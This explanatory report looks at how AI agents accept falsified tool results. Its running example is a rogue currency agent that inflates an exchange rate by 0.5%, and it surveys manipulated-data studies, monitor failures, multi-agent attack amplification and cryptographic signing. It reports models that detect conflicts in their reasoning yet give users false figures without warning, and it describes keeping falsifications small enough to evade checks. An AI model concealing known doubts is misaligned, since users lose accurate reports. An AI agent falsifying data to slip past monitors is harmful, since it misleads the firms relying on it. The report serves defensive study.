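Most of the 14 models were small or medium-sized, so Yang and colleagues repeated the search test with four stronger ones on 90 of the questions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates between 48.9% and 59.3%, and override rates between 33.3% and 40.0%. These rates are only a little better than the main group's average. Some of the samples were small, and Claude Sonnet 5's override rate could plausibly be from 14% to 55%.

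Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found that stronger models can rely on a tool more than weaker ones. Their agents sorted scientific papers into 40 subject areas with help from a graph neural network, a program that classifies each paper partly by its citations. The agent's answer matched the tool's 60% of the time when its language model had 1.5 billion parameters, and about 98% of the time when it had 3 or 7 billion.

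For papers that mostly cited or were cited by papers in other fields, the tool's label was right in only 30% of cases, and the largest model still agreed with it in 97.6%. The tool could also return an anomaly score designed to show where its label was doubtful, but in 83% of queries the largest model called the tool once, accepted the label and never requested the score.

The agents had some reason to rely on the tool. Without any tool, the largest model was right for only 16% of those difficult papers, so the tool's label was usually the better choice. All the models came from one older family, Qwen2.5, and even the largest is tiny by today's standards. The prompt also told them to consult tools before answering.

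Yang and colleagues found the opposite tendency in their trials. Larger models generally accepted fewer false results, though not with every tool. So greater capability doesn't reliably make a model more or less likely to accept a false result. Capability should help most when the model could work out the right answer itself, which it can't do for today's exchange rate.

### Financial agents with manipulated data

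In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) tested agents that recommend stocks. They replayed 23-turn conversations between ten investors and an adviser, once with true data and once with manipulated data. The main manipulation reversed a 1-to-5 risk scale, so that a highly speculative stock rated 5 appeared as a 1. They altered figures and headlines to match.

A later version of the study, *Sell Me This Stock*, covers eight models. Given manipulated data, they recommended stocks too risky for the investor in 65% to 99% of turns. When the agents cited a risk score, it exactly matched the false one in 80% of cases. No agent objected to the data in any of the 1,840 turns.

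Much of the first figure isn't due to the false data. In the earlier version, with seven models, agents given true data already made unsuitable recommendations in 46% to 78% of turns, partly because they had only ten stocks to choose from. Manipulation raised this to between 65% and 93%, which is still a substantial increase.

Wu and colleagues call their main manipulation deliberately extreme and say that anyone comparing the scores with a reference would detect it, so they also tried a milder version in which no score moved by more than one point. None of their automatic monitors detected this version, yet it changed the recommendations 61% as much as the full one. One point on a five-point scale is a far bigger step than 0.5% of an exchange rate, but the rogue operator from the invoice example would use the same method, keeping each falsification small enough to pass the checks.

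*Sell Me This Stock* attributes the failure to citing the data exactly, which is normally a virtue. A model that reports what its tools return, without adding its own guesses, will repeat a false exchange rate as faithfully as a true one.

### Seeing a conflict and staying silent

A model may detect a problem and still give the user the false number. Yang and colleagues found that when models had adopted false content from the search tool or the code executor, only 4.2% of their final answers included a warning to the user that something might be wrong. One model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, produced most of the warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%.

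The reasoning that some models write before answering looks quite different. Two Qwen models make theirs fully available. In the arithmetic cases where they adopted a false result and gave it to the user, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 87.9% and 96.0% of the time, and the correct value 73.0% and 64.2% of the time.

This pattern wasn't universal. The researchers examined the reasoning of six models, but they had only summaries for the four from OpenAI and Google, and these were often missing. GPT-5.4-mini's summaries mentioned a conflict in 4.1% of the arithmetic cases, but a summary may leave out doubts in the full reasoning. The researchers also counted remarks about rounding or formatting as conflicts, so not every conflict they counted was a suspicion that the number was false.

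Nearly every model called the code executor more often when its results were false, which suggests that the false numbers caused some difficulty. Yang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three models just after the code executor returned its first result. The classifiers separated true from false results almost perfectly.

*Sell Me This Stock* reports a similar gap between detection and action. When the researchers had a frontier model compare the data with its own knowledge, it flagged the manipulation in 99% to 100% of turns, but its recommendations were as unsuitable as before.

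Encouraging the calling agent to act on its doubts may be enough for arithmetic, or for a well-known stock whose reputation contradicts its risk score. But there is no sign that a model would doubt 1.3065. The classifiers had been trained on errors of at least 1%, many with the wrong sign, in problems the models could usually solve unaided.

### Instructions, labels and training

Yang and colleagues tried several ways to lower the adoption rate. The simplest was to add an instruction to the prompt. The table gives the average adoption rates for six models.

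| Added instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare returns with prior knowledge and the task's constraints | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicting returns through further tool use | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Tell the user about conflicts | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

The instruction to compare worked best for search and the sub-agent, but it also made models reject some correct returns. Their accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.9% with true search results, and from 68.1% to 63.7% with true summaries. The instruction to verify did not have this effect, so Yang and colleagues recommend it as a starting point.

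The averages don't show the large differences between models. In the arithmetic test, the instruction to verify lowered GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate by 29.1 percentage points and had practically no effect on Gemma-4-31B's.

Neither instruction would help much with the invoice. A model told to verify conflicting returns has to notice a conflict first, and 1.3065 doesn't conflict with anything it knows. The developer could tell it to verify every exchange rate instead, but whether that works depends on which source it checks.

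Labels had a smaller effect. The researchers marked false search results as having low or high reliability and told the models to take the labels into account. The average adoption rate was 70.3% with the low label and 74.9% with the high one, compared with 75.4% without labels. Naming a source, such as Reuters or Reddit, lowered the rate by 3 to 4 points, and the choice of source made little difference.

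Such a label is only as trustworthy as whoever attaches it. A rogue currency agent would label its own rates highly reliable. The firm could instead have its harness attach the label, based on past experience with the agent, but an agent that has just gone rogue would still have a good record.

Further training didn't solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues trained three models on search questions in four ways:

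- In the first, they showed the models successful answers based on true returns.
- In the second, they added examples of models resisting false ones.
- In the third, called direct preference optimisation, they showed pairs of answers to the same false return and trained the model to prefer the one that resisted it.
- In the fourth, they rewarded correct answers, whether the returns were true or false.

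Only preference training lowered the adoption rate of all three models without a large loss of accuracy, and the improvement was small. The best result was for Qwen3-30B, whose adoption rate fell from 83.1% to 78.4%, while its accuracy with true returns fell by 1.7 points. Training on successful answers made GPT-OSS-20B much more likely to accept false returns, even when some of the examples showed how to resist them. The researchers caution that these results apply to the scale of training they tried, and a large AI company could do much more training.

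They also pushed three models' internal activity in the direction associated with false returns while the models were writing. A moderate push made Qwen3-30B adopt fewer false results and give more correct answers. For the other two models, adoption fell without a similar gain in accuracy. A strong push reduced accuracy in all three, even when the returns were true.

All these methods can at best help the model make better use of information it already has, and that information isn't enough to detect a small distortion of an exchange rate. A model trained to distrust such a rate without other evidence would have to distrust true rates equally, which would make the currency agent useless to the firm.

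### Asking a second time

An agent that doubts a number can ask again, but whether this helps depends on what the second answer contains, as Tao and Yin (2026) showed in *When Tools Silently Lie*. Their benchmark, ToxicBench, gives agents small data tables and questions about them, such as which store had the highest revenue. A program between the agent and its tool then alters the result. For example, if Store B earned 450,000 dollars, the altered result might credit that revenue to Store A. The program doesn't change the tables, so an agent can find the right answer by checking the original rows.

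They ran 118 of these tasks with a GPT model in three common agent frameworks. The agents succeeded in 92% to 99% of tasks when the results were true, and altered results lowered that rate by 26 to 39 percentage points. In 14% to 26% of the runs meant to include an altered result, depending on the framework, the agent never received one, so the effect on agents that did must have been greater.

In the main experiments, the program altered only the first suitable result. Doing the task twice and keeping the second answer then worked very well, raising success with Claude Haiku 4.5 from 89% to 100%. When the second attempt instead included the first answer and an instruction to check it, success was only 90%.

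The ranking of the two methods is uncertain because an automatic scorer produced these figures. On a subset of 20 tasks, human judges found that the checking agent and the agent that simply tried again had both answered every task correctly. The success of retrying alone suggests that the agents may have needed fresh data more than advice to be careful.

Tao and Yin then corrupted results repeatedly, altering each suitable one with a probability between 25% and 100%. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent checked its evidence after receiving a false result and still gave the false answer. In 78 of those 101 runs, every relevant check also returned altered data.

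A more controlled test on 24 tasks made the cause clearer. Agents that had started with false evidence received a second chance, twice per task. When the new evidence was true, they got all 48 answers right by starting over and 47 right by reviewing their work. When the new evidence was false in every place that mattered, they got none right with either method.

Asking a rogue currency agent again is much more like dealing with repeated corruption than one-off corruption, because a rogue operator controls every reply. It can make the second answer 1.3065 as well, or a slightly different number if the market has moved. One-off corruption resembles a passing fault, such as a momentary bug or a model miscopying a digit once, and a new request will probably avoid it.

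If each reply were false with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that n further replies are all false would be

qⁿ

If the rogue agent falsifies each reply with probability q = 0.5, the chance that three more requests all return false rates is 12.5%, so the calling agent would usually see at least one true rate. It would still have to work out which of the conflicting rates was true. If the rogue agent always lies to this customer, q = 1 and the chance is 100% however often the calling agent asks. The replies also agree with each other, which the calling agent may take as confirmation.

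*Sell Me This Stock* reports another form of this difficulty. Telling the stock-picking agents to verify their own recommendations failed because the agents checked them against the same manipulated data.

### A second model as monitor

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tried adding a second model to supervise the first. They built a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server, and caused nine kinds of fault in 30 tasks. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a refusal to open a file. With another kind, the tool reported success but returned incomplete or otherwise degraded data.

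Four agents completed 2,100 runs with faults. They gave the correct answer in 45.6% of runs, a wrong or unsupported answer in 17.3%, and no result or an honest report of failure in the rest. Wrong answers were most common, at 38.3% of runs, when the faulty call appeared to succeed. In one suchQcase, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750.

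Kaynar and colleagues call this *silent ingestion*. The agent accepts bad data when it first receives it and builds its answer on it. In 91% of runs where a fault degraded the data without blocking access, agents repeated the affected call at most once. When an agent kept retrying a call that openly failed, it usually ended by admitting that it had no answer.

Reasoning before acting gave some protection. Without it, wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs. An instruction never to invent data lowered them to 13.7%, but it did not help with faults that looked like success, because an agent that accepts its data as valid has no reason to apply the instruction.

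The monitor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, combined with ordinary code. After an error had appeared, it reviewed each further step and could send the agent advice. Before the agent submitted its answer, the monitor also ran these checks:

1. Code looked for the answer's main values in the tool returns and objected if none was there.
2. If the answer contained no value that code could check, the agent had to restate it.
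3. For sums, averages and counts, code repeated the calculation from the data the agent had received.
4. The model checked whether the agent had answered a different question from the one asked.

If the monitor objected, the agent could revise its answer once. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and wrong ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. A third model, Claude Opus 5.5, graded the answers. It is newer than any model tested as the agent in these experiments.

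The improvement was smallest for faults that looked like success, where the share of wrong answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs with this kind of fault, the monitor never intervened because it detected no error. If the agent receives only half the rows, the total it calculates will still match the rows it has.

The invoice would cause the same problem. A check for 1.3065 and 65,325 in the tool returns would find both, because the rogue agent's reply contains them. The recalculation step doesn't cover currency conversion, and Kaynar and colleagues note that the step misread tasks whose answer was a converted total and rejected some correct answers. Even if a developer added the multiplication, the monitor would calculate 50,000 × 1.3065, get 65,325, and accept the slightly distorted total.

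## Why users and later programs may not notice

The accounts assistant's answer to the user might read:

> 50,000 GBP comes to 65,325 USD at today's rate of 1 GBP = 1.3065 USD.

The sentence is fluent, the amount is plausible and the multiplication is correct. But it omits the time and kind of rate, the fact that another company's agent supplied it, and where that agent got it. If the assistant's model had doubts, it probably left them out too, as most models did in the trials by Yang and colleagues.

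*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, describes how users find it harder to tell where information came from and whether anyone verified it when agents retrieve, transform and pass it on before it reaches them.

### Why a small error looks ordinary

Suppose the user remembers that the pound cost about 1.30 dollars yesterday. A rate of 1.3065 could still be genuine, because it could include a dealer's spread or a fee, or the market could have moved overnight. Moves of about this size do happen. According to The Star's *Google published inaccurate US$/RM exchange rate data, the second incident this year* (2024), the dollar rose about 0.44%, from 4.6845 to 4.7050 Malaysian ringgit, between one Thursday's close and the following evening.

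To rule out these explanations, the user would have to open a central bank's page or another rate service, find the right currencies and compare the times. The user would then have a rate and could do the conversion without the assistant. At two minutes each, checking 2,000 invoices a year would take about 67 hours. That would be worthwhile for a firm losing 650,000 dollars, but the user doesn't know about the loss. On a 200-pound invoice, where the false rate costs 1.30 dollars, the check would probably cost more than it saved.

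### How often people check

Surveys differ widely on how often people check AI output. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they rarely or never did. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites two surveys that suggest less checking. In one, by the accounting firm EY, fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content. In the other, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees trusted AI output without checking it. The questions differed, and people may not report their own habits accurately.

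In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they knew. The researchers warn that these users may not check when errors are hard to spot. An exchange rate that is 0.5% too high on the invoice would be such an error. One respondent who didn't check called checking "an extra step". Others had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the AI, so they would be unlikely to notice if an honest agent turned rogue.

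In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded people's behavior rather than asking them about it. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that showed an answer to each. Three of the six answers, chosen at random, were wrong. Participants could open a web search with one click or use any other site, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

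Checking the chatbot's answers was mostly a personal habit. Of 199 people, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check.

The accounts department may well check less than the participants did, because the participants knew that the extension was recording them, had a search button in front of them and earned a small reward for answering. But Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict, and visiting ordinary web pages didn't make participants more accurate. A published exchange rate is much easier to find. A user who decides to check 1.3065 will probably find 1.3000 within a minute or two, and then has to judge whether a difference of 0.65 cents matters.

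*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) also found no significant difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers when they saw only the answer. When people also saw an uncertainty rating for the output, they reported searching the internet for 51.2% of the wrong answers and 39.7% of the right ones. Ratings for individual tokens, the word fragments a model processes, had no such effect.

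An uncertainty rating could direct a user's attention to doubtful answers, but it may not help with the invoice. The assistant copied 1.3065 from a tool return, so there is little uncertainty about what the return contained. To be useful here, the rating would have to reflect the chance that the currency agent is lying, which is information the assistant doesn't have.

### What people catch

People who do examine an AI's work can still miss errors in it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct. In others it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, or a silent defect that did not.

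Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and some had the evidence but misinterpreted it.

All three mistakes are possible with the invoice. The obvious check is to repeat the multiplication, which seems to confirm the answer. Only a rate from another source could reveal the error, and a user who has one might still attribute the difference to a fee.

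Dissanayake and colleagues had first interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said they stopped paying attention once a system was doing a good job. Another had become more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. A rate of 100 dollars to the pound would probably make the accounts department more careful too, but a rogue agent whose errors never exceed 0.5% gives its users no such warning.

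Asking the assistant to explain its figure could make a false figure harder to detect. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers about documents with different kinds of help. Explanations written by a language model made them faster, but also made them rely more on the answers and catch fewer of the wrong ones. Passages retrieved from the document were a better compromise between speed and catching errors. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which explanations made people agree more with an AI whether or not it was right.

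For a currency conversion, the equivalent of the original passage is the data that Frankfurter returned. The user doesn't have this data, and if asked for a copy, the rogue operator could change 1.3 to 1.3065 there too.

None of these experiments involved an exchange rate, so they don't show what share of users would catch a 0.5% error. They do suggest that the share depends on whether something makes the error visible, and in a currency conversion neither the assistant's sentence nor the arithmetic does.

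### Whether a confirmation step helps

The firm could have the assistant ask for approval before it pays, with a request such as "Pay 65,325 USD for invoice of 50,000 GBP, at 1.3065?" An approver would probably stop a payment of 5,000,000 dollars, and perhaps one of 38,460, and might also notice the wrong supplier or a duplicate invoice. But the approver sees the same false figure as the first user and has nothing new to compare it with.

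Approvers may also be less attentive than the firm expects. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs, known as dark patterns. Supervision helped avoid the dark patterns, but people's attention narrowed to the path the agent had chosen, and they sometimes accepted its actions passively. If the assistant has already picked a currency agent and filled in the payment, an approver may check that the form is complete without questioning the rate.

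Showing users more detail doesn't necessarily help them notice. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewing the work of a computer-operating agent missed small errors that had a large impact when they saw a long list of its steps with summaries in between. A redesigned display reduced the time they spent finding errors. For the invoice, a complete list of the assistant's steps would include two accurate entries, "asked the currency agent" and "received 1.3065".

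In the first study in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), six of the eight participants said they were unsure when to check an agent's work, even though they could take over at any time. One of the eight would rather do the whole job than check every step. The paper therefore favours having the agent ask for confirmation at chosen points. For the invoice, the natural point is just after the rate arrives, before other programs use it.

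A confirmation is much more useful if the firm's own code adds a rate from an independent source. For example, the screen could show "reference rate 1.3000, difference 325 USD" next to the assistant's figure. This makes the silent error visible, and the programmers usually caught visible errors. The approver would still have to decide whether the difference was a legitimate fee.

### From the answer into the firm's records

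If the user accepts the answer, other programs will use the number, and most of them keep even less information about it than the sentence contained. The table shows what they might keep.

| Place | What it might store | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Payment order | 65,325 USD, the supplier's name, the invoice number | The rate and everything about it |
| Ledger | 50,000 GBP owed, 65,325 USD paid | The rate's source, time and kind |
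| The assistant's stored memory | "On 6 October, 1 GBP = 1.3065 USD" | The source, and that nobody checked it |
| A second agent's report | "Pounds currently cost 1.3065 dollars, according to the ledger" | That the ledger's figure came from the currency agent |

The payment order may also omit the exchange rate, which would be a useful clue. If the supplier asked about the amount, someone would have to divide 65,325 by 50,000 to recover the rate, then find the original conversation to learn where it came from.

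Firms routinely compare their ledger with their bank statement. Here both show 65,325 dollars, because the program that paid the invoice and the program that recorded it used the same answer. The comparison would catch a missing or duplicate payment, but not a false rate that both records are based on.

An error saved in memory can affect later tasks. Some agents save notes from one conversation and read them in the next. If the assistant saves 1.3065 as a fact, it might use the number the next morning without contacting the currency agent. The firm could therefore keep using the false rate after removing the rogue agent.

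A second agent can turn one false reply into a much larger error. Suppose a budgeting agent reads the latest rate from the ledger and estimates the cost of the coming year's 2,000 invoices, each for 50,000 pounds. At 1.3065, it sets aside 130,650,000 dollars instead of 130,000,000. The currency agent's one false rate caused an overpayment of 325 dollars, but it makes the budget 650,000 dollars too high. The firm hasn't lost this money, though it may have borrowed money or postponed other spending to set it aside.

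False records can also make correct rates look wrong. If the rogue agent has added 0.5% to every rate for a year, a program that compares new rates with the ledger's history will detect nothing unusual. When the firm changes to an honest agent, the new rates will look about 0.5% too low, and the program may flag those instead.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* lists this kind of spread among the failures that become more likely as agents work with less supervision. An agent can continue for many steps with incorrect information that the user never sees, and the user may regain control only after the agent has taken consequential actions. By then, correcting the invoice means recovering 325 dollars from the supplier and changing the ledger, the assistant's memory and the budget.

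Storing a source with each number would make that repair easier. The assistant could write "1.3065, from the currency agent, 6 October, unchecked", and other programs could copy the whole entry. But a plain-text label isn't secure on its own, because current agents don't separate trusted data, such as labels of origin, from untrusted data (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*).

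### Measuring the spread with HARP

*HARP* (Harm Amplification through Role Perturbation; Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) measured how an attack's effects spread through a finance system. The system has seven specialist agents, including a financial analyst, a risk assessor and a customer service agent. A router chooses which agents to consult, and a final program approves or rejects the request according to fixed rules.

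They ran each request twice from the same starting data, once normally and once with an attack, and recorded what every agent did. Each agent received a harm score, the average of two scores from AI models and one from a formula, for how far its work in the attacked run differed from its work in the normal one. They then calculated

local harm = the sum of the scores of the agents under attack

global harm = the sum of the scores of all agents that took part

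amplification = global harm / local harm

An amplification of 1 means only the attacked agents changed their behaviour. If it is 3, the other agents' scores add up to twice the attacked agents' total.

In one of their attacks, which is close to the currency case, the compromised financial analyst reports a stock price that is too high. The table compares this attack with the others when the system had no defence. Each of the last three rows is an average over three scenarios.

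| Attack | Success rate | Local harm | Global harm | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent raises a stock price | 44% | 0.16 | 0.55 | 3.4 |
| One agent lowers a risk rating | 88% | 0.24 | 1.09 | 4.6 |
| One agent redirects a transfer | 42% | 0.27 | 0.98 | 3.7 |
| Several agents collude | 69% | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.5 |
| Corrupted information misleads several honest agents | 71% | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.6 |
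| The attack is delayed or persists in memory | 60% | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.5 |

Attacks on one agent had an average amplification of 3.91. Rahman and colleagues explain that other agents treat a specialist's output as evidence and build on it. The false risk rating succeeded most often because later agents used it to decide whether a request was legitimate. A false exchange rate could have a similar effect if a program used the converted dollar amount to decide whether a payment needed approval.

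The attacks in the corrupted information row resemble a false exchange rate in a ledger that several honest agents read. They succeeded 58% of the time on average, more often than collusion, delayed attacks or attacks on a single agent. Their amplification was low, partly because of how it is defined. If most of the affected agents count as targets, their scores are in both sums and the ratio stays near 1. Amplification is therefore a poor way to rank attacks by danger.

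It also doesn't measure money. The formula for each agent's score includes a comparison of the numbers in its two outputs. If N is the set of numbers in the attacked run and N⁰ the set in the normal run, the difference is

d = 1 − |N ∩ N⁰| / |N ∪ N⁰|

The distance d between two runs is 1 minus the share of their different numbers that appear in both. For the invoice, the normal run would contain 50,000, 1.3000 and 65,000, and the attacked run 50,000, 1.3065 and 65,325. One of the five different numbers appears in both, so d = 0.8. If the rogue agent reported 100 dollars to the pound and a total of 5,000,000, d would also be 0.8. The comparison shows that a false number has spread, but not whether it is off by half a percent or by a factor of 77.

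A separate score, from 0 to 1, measured the impact on the whole run. The false stock price scored only 0.05, compared with 0.31 for the false risk rating, so it reached other agents but did little damage by this measure. According to the study's stealth score, the manipulation was not apparent from the final answer in any of the cases.

Rahman and colleagues also built a defence called IntegrityGuard, in which a language model compares each agent's final output with its task and the tool results it received. It reduced the success rate of the false stock price from 44% to 6%, but only 78% of harmless requests still went through. If IntegrityGuard had access to the currency agent's tool results, it would find 1.3000 there and 1.3065 in the reply, and should block the reply. A guard in the firm's own system wouldn't have that access so, like the monitor that Kaynar and colleagues tested, it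 would detect nothing wrong.

The experiment used synthetic data, ran every agent on the small, old model gpt-4o-mini, and excluded malicious tools. Two runs of a language model tend to differ somewhat even without an attack, which may account for part of the global harm. The exact ratios probably won't carry over to a present-day accounting system, but a false rate can spread even when the model isn't weak, because a budgeting agent that reads the ledger correctly will use it too.

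### How people noticed real wrong rates

Several false exchange rates have appeared in public, all because of faults and not rogue agents.

On the evening of 1 January 2024, Google and other websites wrongly showed the Polish zloty falling sharply. TVN24's *Google Poland issues statement regarding zloty exchange rates turmoil* (2024) gives the false rate as 5.73 zloty per euro, about 32% above the true rate of roughly 4.34. Aletihad's *Google glitch undervalues Poland's zloty by a fifth* (2024) puts the peak on Google's converter at 5.20.

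People noticed at once and began speculating about it on X. The Polish finance minister called the rate fake and posted a screenshot from Bloomberg, whose figures didn't show the fall. According to TVN24, Google said it displayed rates as outside providers delivered them, and it temporarily switched off the display. Google was like an honest agent with a faulty source.

Malaysia had two such incidents that year. In early February, Google showed 6.24 ringgit per dollar when the market rate was about 4.75, according to BusinessToday's *BNM Claims Google Published Inaccurate MYR Exchange Rates* (2024). On 15 March it showed 4.98, according to New Straits Times' *Ringgit did not hit RM4.98 to US$1, Google data inaccurate* (2024). The highest rate between banks that day was 4.7075, so the second error was about 6%. The false rate spread on social media, and Malaysia's central bank publicly rejected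 it the next day. Google apologised, blamed a third party's data and advised people to check official sources before making financial decisions, according to Selangor Journal (2024).

The smallest of these errors, 6%, is still about 12 times as large as the rogue agent's. If Google had been wrong by 0.5% on New Year's Day, it would have shown 4.36 zloty per euro instead of 4.34, and probably nobody would have posted about it.

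A program may act on a false rate before anyone sees it, as happened at Synthetix, a platform where people trade digital assets that follow the prices of currencies and other goods. On 25 June 2019, one of its data providers began reporting a price for the Korean won that was 1,000 times too high. Synthetix had a rule for discarding outliers, but an earlier fault that its monitoring missed had left only two sources for the won. The program averaged the correct price and the false one, which gave a price about 500 times too high.

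A trading bot detected the error and traded in and out of the false price. Synthetix put the bot's profit at more than a billion dollars in less than an hour, but most of that was on paper. *Synthetix Lost 37 Million sETH in an Oracle Attack* (Shome, 2019) explained that the 37 million digital tokens involved had no reliable dollar value because so few were traded. The bot hadn't falsified the price it exploited, although the headline calls the incident an attack.

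Users alerted the company, which stopped the price feed, halting all trading. The bot's owner agreed to reverse the trades in return for a reward. The bot had found the error before the company did because it was searching for prices it could profit from. The firm's payment program doesn't search for such prices and would send the 65,325 dollars.

Thousands of people could see all these errors, and some of them knew the true rate or had money at stake. But the rogue agent's reply goes to one customer. The finance minister won't see it, other customers may be receiving correct rates, and a supplier who gets 250 pounds too much may be the only outsider with a chance to notice.

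## What encryption, signatures and attestation prove about a reply

Since so few people could notice the false rate, the firm might want the reply to carry some proof. Cryptography offers several kinds, and they support different claims:

- *Nobody altered the reply in transit.* The calling agent received exactly what the remote agent sent.
- *The reply came from this agent*, and not from an impostor.
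- *The data came from this source*, such as a central bank or Frankfurter.
- *The data is true.* A pound really did cost 1.3000 dollars.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. When Google showed a false rate for the zloty, the number had come from an outside provider as usual, according to Google.

Most of the mechanisms below rely on *digital signatures*. The signer uses a private key to compute a short code from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code fits the data. If a single digit of the data changes, the check fails.

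| Mechanism | Who vouches for what | What the caller verifies | Which lie survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection (TLS) | The server proves that it holds the key for its web address | The right server sent the traffic, and nobody changed it on the way | Anything the server's operator chooses to send |
| Signed Agent Card | The operator signs the agent's name, address and skills | The card is as the operator wrote it | Any false reply |
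| Signed reply | The remote agent signs its answer | The answer is as the agent signed it | A rate falsified before signing |
| Publisher's signature | The publisher signs the currencies, value and time | The record is the publisher's own | An old record, or the publisher's mistake |
| Web-data proof | A second party confirms what a website sent | The data came from that website | An old answer, or the website's mistake |
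| Hardware attestation | A chip signs a fingerprint of the running code | The expected code is running | Code written to lie, or false input to honest code |

### Encrypted connections

TLS is the encryption behind web addresses that begin with "https". When the accounts assistant connects to the currency agent, the agent's server presents a certificate in which a widely trusted organisation confirms that a particular key belongs to the agent's web address. The server proves that it holds the key, and the two sides agree on secret session keys, which they use to encrypt everything they send and to attach codes that reveal any change.

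With TLS, an outsider on the link can't change 1.3000 to 1.3065 without breaking the connection, but the operator can, because it writes the reply before TLS encrypts it.

The remote agent's request to Frankfurter uses a separate TLS connection, which lets the agent's tool verify that the answer came from Frankfurter. The assistant took no part in that connection, and a recording of it supplied by the operator wouldn't prove anything. Both ends of a TLS connection hold the same session keys, so the operator could use them to forge a recording in which Frankfurter returns 1.3065.

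### Signed Agent Cards

A signature on an Agent Card protects the information that the calling agent reads before it connects. Ghumare describes how this works in A2A 1.0:

1. The operator's software puts the card's fields into a standard order and spacing, so that the same card always produces the same bytes.
2. It signs those bytes and adds the signature to the card, along with the name of the key and the web address of the public key.
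3. The calling agent's software rebuilds the bytes from the card it received, gets the public key and checks the signature.

AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for a framework for building agents, explains why cards need signatures as well as TLS. TLS protects only one connection, but the signature stays with the card and can still be checked after the card has been saved or passed on through a registry. An intruder who changes the address in a stored card would invalidate the signature.

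The signature check is only as reliable as the public key. In Ghumare's example the key is on the agent's own website, but an impostor could also sign a card and put the key on its own site. AG2 therefore refers to a key that the client already trusts. The Linux Foundation and the Agentic AI Foundation both advertise signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification", but Ghumare writes that signing protects the card's integrity but doesn't establish identity, and that the caller must decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

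Verifying the rogue currency agent's identity doesn't prevent it from sending a false exchange rate. Every field on its card may be accurate, since it does convert currencies at the stated address, but it sends the rate later, in a reply that the card's signature doesn't cover.

### When the rogue agent signs 1.3065

Suppose the firm goes further and insists that the currency agent sign each reply. Let m be the reply, including the rate, the time and a random number that the assistant put in its request. The agent calculates the signature s with its private key k:

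s = Sign(k, m)

The firm's harness then uses the public key K to calculate Verify(K, m, s), which gives "valid" only if the holder of k signed exactly this m. The random number stops anyone from passing off an older reply as the answer to this request.

The rogue agent writes 1.3065 into m and signs it. The harness now runs its checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The certificate belongs to the currency agent's web address | Passes |
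| The operator's signature on the Agent Card is valid | Passes |
| The agent's signature on the reply is valid | Passes |
| The reply contains the random number from this request | Passes |
| A pound costs 1.3065 dollars | None of the checks covers this |

If someone on the network changed the falsified rate of 1.3065 back to the correct 1.3000, the signature check would fail and the harness would reject the true rate.

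Unlike an encrypted connection, a signed reply gives customers evidence that the operator can't easily deny later. If the operator quoted 1.3000 to one customer and 1.3065 to another for the same minute, the two customers could compare their signed replies. But they would have to find each other first, and the operator might claim that an intruder had used its key.

Storing the replies in a shared record that nobody can rewrite, such as a blockchain, would make them better evidence but no more accurate. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) favours using blockchains to record where information came from, but says that a blockchain alone can't establish whether retrieved information is true.

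A signature of the type in Ghumare's example takes up only 64 bytes, and a computer makes or checks one in well under a millisecond. It takes more work to keep the private keys safe, replace them, and tell callers which public keys to trust.

### A signature from the rate's publisher

The rogue agent can sign its own false reply because it holds the key. It couldn't do this if the signature had to come from whoever published the rate. Suppose a publisher issued records like this invented one, each with a signature over all the fields:

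```json
{"base": "GBP", "quote": "USD", "rate": "1.3000",
 "kind": "reference rate", "time": "2026-10-06T14:15:00Z"}
```

The remote agent would forward the record and signature untouched, and the firm's harness would check them with the publisher's public key. The rogue agent then has these choices:

| What the rogue agent forwards | Publisher's signature | Dollar figure |
|---|---|---|
| The true record | Valid | 65,000 |
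| The record with 1.3000 changed to 1.3065 | Invalid | None, because the harness rejects it |
| 1.3065 without a signature | Missing | 65,325, unless the harness requires a signature |
| A genuine record from 29 September, with a rate of 1.3130 | Valid | 65,650, unless the harness checks the time |
| The true record, with a false total | Valid | 65,325, if the assistant uses the agent's total |

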